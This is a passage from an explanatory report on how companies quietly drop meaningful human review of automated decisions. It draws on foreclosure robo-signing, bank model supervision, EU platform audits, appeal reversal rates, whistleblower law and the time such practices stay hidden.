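A lawyer for the other side repeatedly told Stephan not to answer, arguing that preparing documents for a lawsuit was confidential. Fannie Mae, the mortgage company that had brought the case, then tried to keep the deposition from the public, but the court refused, according to Justia's *Federal Nat'l Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury*. On 24 September, Judge Keith Powers found that Stephan had acted in bad faith and ordered Fannie Mae to pay some of Bradbury's legal fees, Mainebiz's *Ruling finds mortgage co in bad faith*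 reported. GMAC, by then called Ally Financial, halted evictions in 23 states.

Two warnings came in May 2006, more than four years earlier. A Florida court penalised GMAC for the same practices, as Maine's highest court noted in *Federal National Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury*, but the Florida order was unpublished. A law firm also completed a 147-page report for Fannie Mae on the claims of Nye Lavalle, who had found that some servicers routinely filed false foreclosure documents. That report was confidential, according to Liddell and Liddell. By then, Lavalle had been writing to Fannie Mae's executives and lawyers for two years.

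#### The review that regulators abandoned

In April 2011, federal regulators ordered 14 mortgage servicers to hire independent consultants to review foreclosures from 2009 and 2010 and identify borrowers who had lost money through errors. About 4.3 million borrowers were eligible, according to GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2013), and the consultants had more than 800,000 loans to review by December 2012. Some files ran to more than 2,000 pages, and a full review could take 50 hours. Even at an average of ten hours each, 800,000 reviews would have kept 4,000 people busy for a year.

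The consultants also used different numbers of test questions, about 2,600 for one and 16,000 for another, so two borrowers with the same problem could have received different answers. The servicers had proposed their own consultants. Regulators checked the consultants' independence before approving them, but the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, later dismissed one over independence concerns.

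In January 2013 the regulators ended the review at 11 of the 14 servicers, which covered about 90% of the eligible borrowers. These servicers would instead sort borrowers into categories and pay each one between a few hundred dollars and $125,000, without anyone deciding who had suffered harm. By July the review had ended at all the servicers the Federal Reserve supervised, according to the Federal Reserve's *Independent Foreclosure Review*. The settlement eventually included $3.9 billion in cash for 4.4 million homeowners, an average of just under $900 each.

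By then this may have been the best option, since borrowers were waiting for money while the consultants read files. GAO later found that the negotiated total was generally within a reasonable range, according to Orrick's *GAO Recommends Enhanced Oversight Of Independent Foreclosure Review Settlements* (2014). But a reasonable total can still go to the wrong people, and a comment in *G.A.O. Report Sees Deeper Bank Flaws in Foreclosures* pointed out that only a thorough review of the files could have shown whether the payments matched the harm.

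A signature proves at most that somebody was present, not that they examined anything. In Stephan's case, the notary's certificate was meant to prove that he had appeared before the notary, but he hadn't. An "approved by" field in an insurer's decision log is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that someone using a clerk's account clicked a button. To prove that the clerk examined the cases, the insurer needs evidence that is hard to produce without examining them, such as how many deliberately planted errors the clerk caught.

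### How bank supervisors check models

Long before language models existed, banks used statistical models to assess loans and detect fraud, and their supervisors have well-developed methods for checking those models. Validation tests whether a model works and identifies its limits. Validators examine the model's design and data, and compare its outputs with what happened afterwards, such as whether borrowers rated as safe repaid their loans. The bank then monitors whether changes in its customers or markets have made the model less accurate.

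The people who challenge a model need expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to force a change. U.S. Bancorp's anti-money-laundering staff knew the caps on alerts were too low but couldn't get management to raise them.

Guidance from 2011 shaped this work until 17 April 2026, when the three main federal bank regulators replaced it, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps validation, monitoring and independent challenge but gives banks much more discretion. It drops the expectation of an annual review, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not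 following it, although they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices.

The guidance also excludes generative AI, AI agents, and simple rule-based software. U.S. Bancorp's alert system might therefore fall outside it, and a language model that took over the investigators' work would too. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced a forthcoming request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

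#### Validating the model without testing the reviewer

Model validation may not reveal rubber-stamping, and can even make it look like evidence that the model is accurate. Suppose a bank's software recommends closing 9,500 of 10,000 alerts as harmless, and investigators agree with 9,400 of those recommendations. If validators treat the investigators' verdicts as correct, they will conclude that about 99% of the software's recommendations to close were right. They would get the same figure if the investigators had approved nearly everything unread. The validators could avoid this by having a few hundred of the closed alerts reviewed a second time.

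In November 2026 the OCC published a framework that addresses human review more directly. OCC (2026) calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order, and lists 16 topics for examiners to consider, including human control. It distinguishes approval before an action from monitoring by someone with the authority and "practical ability to intervene", according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The words "practical ability" could help examiners, because an employee monitoring 5,000 payments an hour may have full authority to stop one but no time to notice it. However, the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

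The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI and states in a footnote that a human has "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. Readers cannot check this, just as an insurer's customers cannot check that a clerk read their claim.

According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI. *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (The Financial Express) reported that federal regulators were questioning banks about their AI use by June but weren't yet being prescriptive.

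Supervisors may be the best-placed outsiders, because they can demand the change log, the number of alerts per investigator and the results of below-threshold tests before any customer complains. But they have to know what to ask for, and U.S. Bancorp hid its caps from them. They also need the power to act on weak review before it causes a loss. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make supervisory criticism harder to issue, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Bank examination findings are normally confidential, so customers usually hear about a problem only if it leads to a public penalty.

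### What platform auditors conclude

The EU's DSA requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. Nineteen providers published the first round of reports at the end of 2024, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). For each legal obligation, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. An auditor who can't get enough evidence may decline to give a conclusion.

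Two of the obligations concern human moderators. The first requires platforms to publish moderator headcounts. An auditor can easily check these against payroll records, but even accurate headcounts can't reveal rubber-stamping. The second, which is much more relevant to quiet withdrawal, bars platforms from deciding users' complaints solely by automated means. To test this properly, an auditor would have to sample complaints and look for evidence that a person examined each one.

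Audits of X, formerly Twitter, show that an auditor can treat a documented process differently from proof that the process works. In the audit report published by X (2025), the company asserts that it complied, and the auditor gives "reasonable assurance" about that assertion. One obligation concerns telling users that they can take a moderation dispute to an outside body, where a person can look at it again. The auditor's conclusion on this obligation was positive with comments, and it recommended no measures because X had defined processes for meeting the obligation, according to the response by X (2025).

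X's auditor was stricter about the requirement that platforms keep the documents behind their assessments of the risks they pose to society. The DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that other auditors consistently gave positive conclusions on this requirement, but X's gave none because it couldn't verify that the documents had survived or had ever existed. Auditors should apply the same standard to human review. If they find no record of what moderators looked at, they should say that they can't tell whether the moderators examined anything, instead of accepting a flow chart that includes a human review step.

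Auditors also declined to give an opinion on some risk obligations in four cases where the European Commission was already investigating the provider. This was understandable because the legal question was open, but it left readers without a conclusion where they had most reason to want one. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) lists better auditing among the ways to verify what platforms report about their moderators.

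Outsiders can run a simpler test without access to a platform's records by reporting posts and timing the replies. *Rights without reach* (2025), by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, found highly uniform processing times on TikTok and X. HateAid took this as a sign that software was deciding many of the reports, although the platforms didn't label those decisions as automated. Uniform times suggest automation because people take longer over difficult posts, but they don't prove it, since a platform could hold its moderators' decisions and send the replies on a schedule. The test is easy enough to repeat every month, and a sudden change from varied to uniform times would be worth investigating.

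### What reversal rates on appeal can tell

A rise in the share of appeals that succeed can show that decisions have got worse, as it did at YouTube when moderators went home in 2020. The EU now produces a lot of data on such reversals.

Users filed 165 million complaints with platforms in the DSA's first two years, and the platforms reversed about 30% of the decisions they challenged, according to European Commission figures in heise online's *50 million times right*. Independent dispute bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes between users and platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and Facebook in the first half of 2025, and users won 52% of the concluded cases.

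One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. Where it could see the content, it disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases:

| Type of case | Share in which the Centre disagreed with the platform |
|---|---|
| Posts that the platform removed | 52% |
| Posts that the platform left up | 63% |
| Posts left up after a report of hate speech | 70% |
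| Posts removed under rules on restricted goods | 65% |

The disputes about posts left up are especially valuable because the DSA Transparency Database omits those decisions.

#### Why half of appeals can succeed when few decisions are wrong

The few people who appeal tend to have stronger cases, so, as at YouTube, these figures do not mean that half of all decisions are wrong. Assuming complaints were spread evenly over the two years, platforms received about 23,000 for every dispute that an outside body handled in early 2025.

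Suppose our insurer refuses 10,000 claims and 5% of the refusals are wrong. Of the 500 customers who were wrongly refused, 10% appeal, while 1% of the other 9,500 do. That makes 50 justified appeals and 95 unjustified ones. If the appeals staff decide every case correctly, 34% of appeals succeed, which is nearly seven times the true error rate.

More generally, let e be the share of decisions that are wrong, g the share of wronged people who appeal, and b the share of other people who appeal. The reversal rate R then follows from

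R / (1 − R) = [e / (1 − e)] × (g / b)

In the example, g / b is 10. As long as that ratio stays the same, the reversal rate rises when the error rate does. If the insurer's reviewers grow careless and 10% of refusals are wrong, the reversal rate rises from 34% to 53%. Appeals increase only from 145 to 190, so the reversal rate is the clearer signal.

But the ratio can also change. If half of the customers with weak cases stopped appealing, perhaps because the insurer introduced a longer form, the reversal rate would rise to about 51% with no change in the quality of review. This makes trends in the European figures hard to interpret. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible cases in March 2026 as in April 2025, and the newer users may well have brought different kinds of cases than the early users did.

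An insurer could reduce this problem by also re-examining a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. In the example, that would show directly whether the error rate was 5% or 10%, and what share of customers with good cases never appeal (here, 90%).

#### How early appeals work

A company can chart its own reversal rate every week, so it may notice a problem within a month or two. Outsiders usually wait for an annual or six-monthly report. Either way, the signal appears only after some people have received wrong decisions, so it comes too late for them, though it may protect later customers.

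Appeals also reveal only errors that somebody wants to contest. Patients don't appeal against a dangerous prescription they asked for, and money launderers don't complain when an investigator closes an alert unread. In those cases, the reversal rate can't help detect missing review.

Platforms can also limit what outside bodies find out. Appeals Centre Europe reports that the share of cases in which platforms supplied the content has stopped rising, and that they almost never supply it for account suspensions. HateAid found that some dispute bodies failed to respond for months. A high reversal rate could come from software, tired moderators or a badly written rule, so it is a good reason to ask for the review logs but can't replace them.

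### What insiders know, and who protects them

Employees can see all three forms of withdrawal as they happen, including rubber-stamping, which rarely appears in public records. For example, a clerk whose daily quota doubles knows it on the first morning. Meta's staff said that moderation teams had shrunk months before the company's next DSA report was due, and former Cigna employees helped reporters explain how the company's doctors denied claims in batches.

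Insiders' reports have limits because most employees see only their own team, anonymous accounts are hard to check, and someone facing dismissal may exaggerate. Documents are therefore much more useful than opinions. A screenshot showing that a reviewer closed 400 cases in a day would let a regulator ask for that day's records.

Employees may also not realise that anything is wrong. Stephan disclosed GMAC's practice only when a lawyer questioned him, and he said that he was following the company's procedures. Reviewers who haven't been told what the company promised its customers can't know that it has broken the promise. An insurer could fix this cheaply by displaying the review commitment on the screen where clerks approve claims, along with the address of someone outside the department to contact if they can't keep it.

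#### Legal protection in 2026

Whistleblower protection depends largely on whether the employer has broken a law or only a promise. In the EU, a 2019 directive forbids retaliation against people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, including data protection and financial services. They may go to an authority without telling their employer first. If they go to the press, they are generally protected only if official channels have failed or the danger is urgent.

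A clerk at our insurer who reported that staff approved refusals in ten seconds would have a good case for protection, because the company would probably be making solely automated decisions without telling customers. An underwriter who reported that nobody really oversees the AI that sets health insurance prices would have a less certain case. The directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but the Act's oversight duties for such systems don't apply until December 2027, so until then there may be no breach to report.

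American whistleblower protection varies by state and industry. California protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of any state or federal law. A physician in California who reported ten-second refusals of health claims could cite the state's Physicians Make Decisions Act. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can pay them 10–30% of the money it collects if penalties exceed $1 million. These federal rules would help a clerk only if the company had misled investors about human review, for instance by presenting it as a safeguard against lawsuits.

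An employee is in a weaker position if human review was only an internal policy. Reducing it may be unwise but legal, and a confidentiality agreement may then carry more weight. If the company advertised human review, the employee's position is somewhere in between, because breaking that promise may count as misleading consumers. Few clerks could tell which of these applies to them, and they could lose their jobs if they guess wrong. A company that means its commitment could remove the doubt by promising not to punish anyone who reports a breach, even if the breach is legal.

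Even well-protected reports can achieve nothing. U.S. Bancorp's staff warned their managers, and Lavalle warned Fannie Mae, but both warnings stayed with organisations that had reasons not to act on them. If a copy had gone to a regulator, somebody without a stake in the practice would at least have read it, though that wouldn't have guaranteed a better result.

### How long withdrawals stay hidden

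Dates exist for four of the cases, although none of them shows exactly when careful review stopped or whether it ever took place:

| Case | Earliest dated evidence | When the public learned | Delay | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMAC affidavits | May 2006, Florida court order | September 2010 | 4 years 4 months | A homeowner's lawyer |
| U.S. Bancorp's alert caps | November 2011, staff test results | February 2018 | 6 years 3 months | Prosecutors and regulators |
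| Cigna's batch refusals | 2014, estimate of savings | March 2023 | About 9 years | Reporters |
| Meta's moderation | March 2026, announcement without figures | June 2026 | 14 weeks | Employees, through reporters |

The first three delays are minimums, because the practices had already begun by the earliest date. Meta's delay is short partly because the company had announced its general plan, which gave reporters a reason to ask how far it had gone. Thousands of people also knew about the cuts, whereas a small department could keep U.S. Bancorp's caps or Cigna's spreadsheets secret.

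Four cases are too few to establish a typical delay. They also leave out every withdrawal that nobody has exposed, so the usual delay is probably longer than the table suggests. But in the three older cases, somebody held written evidence years before the public did, in an unpublished order, a bank's test results or an insurer's estimate. Even sworn testimony spread slowly, and nine months passed between Stephan's Florida deposition and the halt to evictions.

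Delay also makes the damage harder to repair. Suppose our insurer's clerks stop examining its 20,000 refusals a year, each of which takes ten minutes to review properly. If someone discovers this after three months, the insurer has 5,000 refusals to re-examine, which takes about 830 hours. After four years and four months, as at GMAC, it has almost 87,000, which takes more than 14,000 hours. By then some customers will have moved or died, and hospitals may have discarded their invoices. The insurer will be tempted to do what the mortgage servicers did and pay everyone a little without finding out whom it had wronged.
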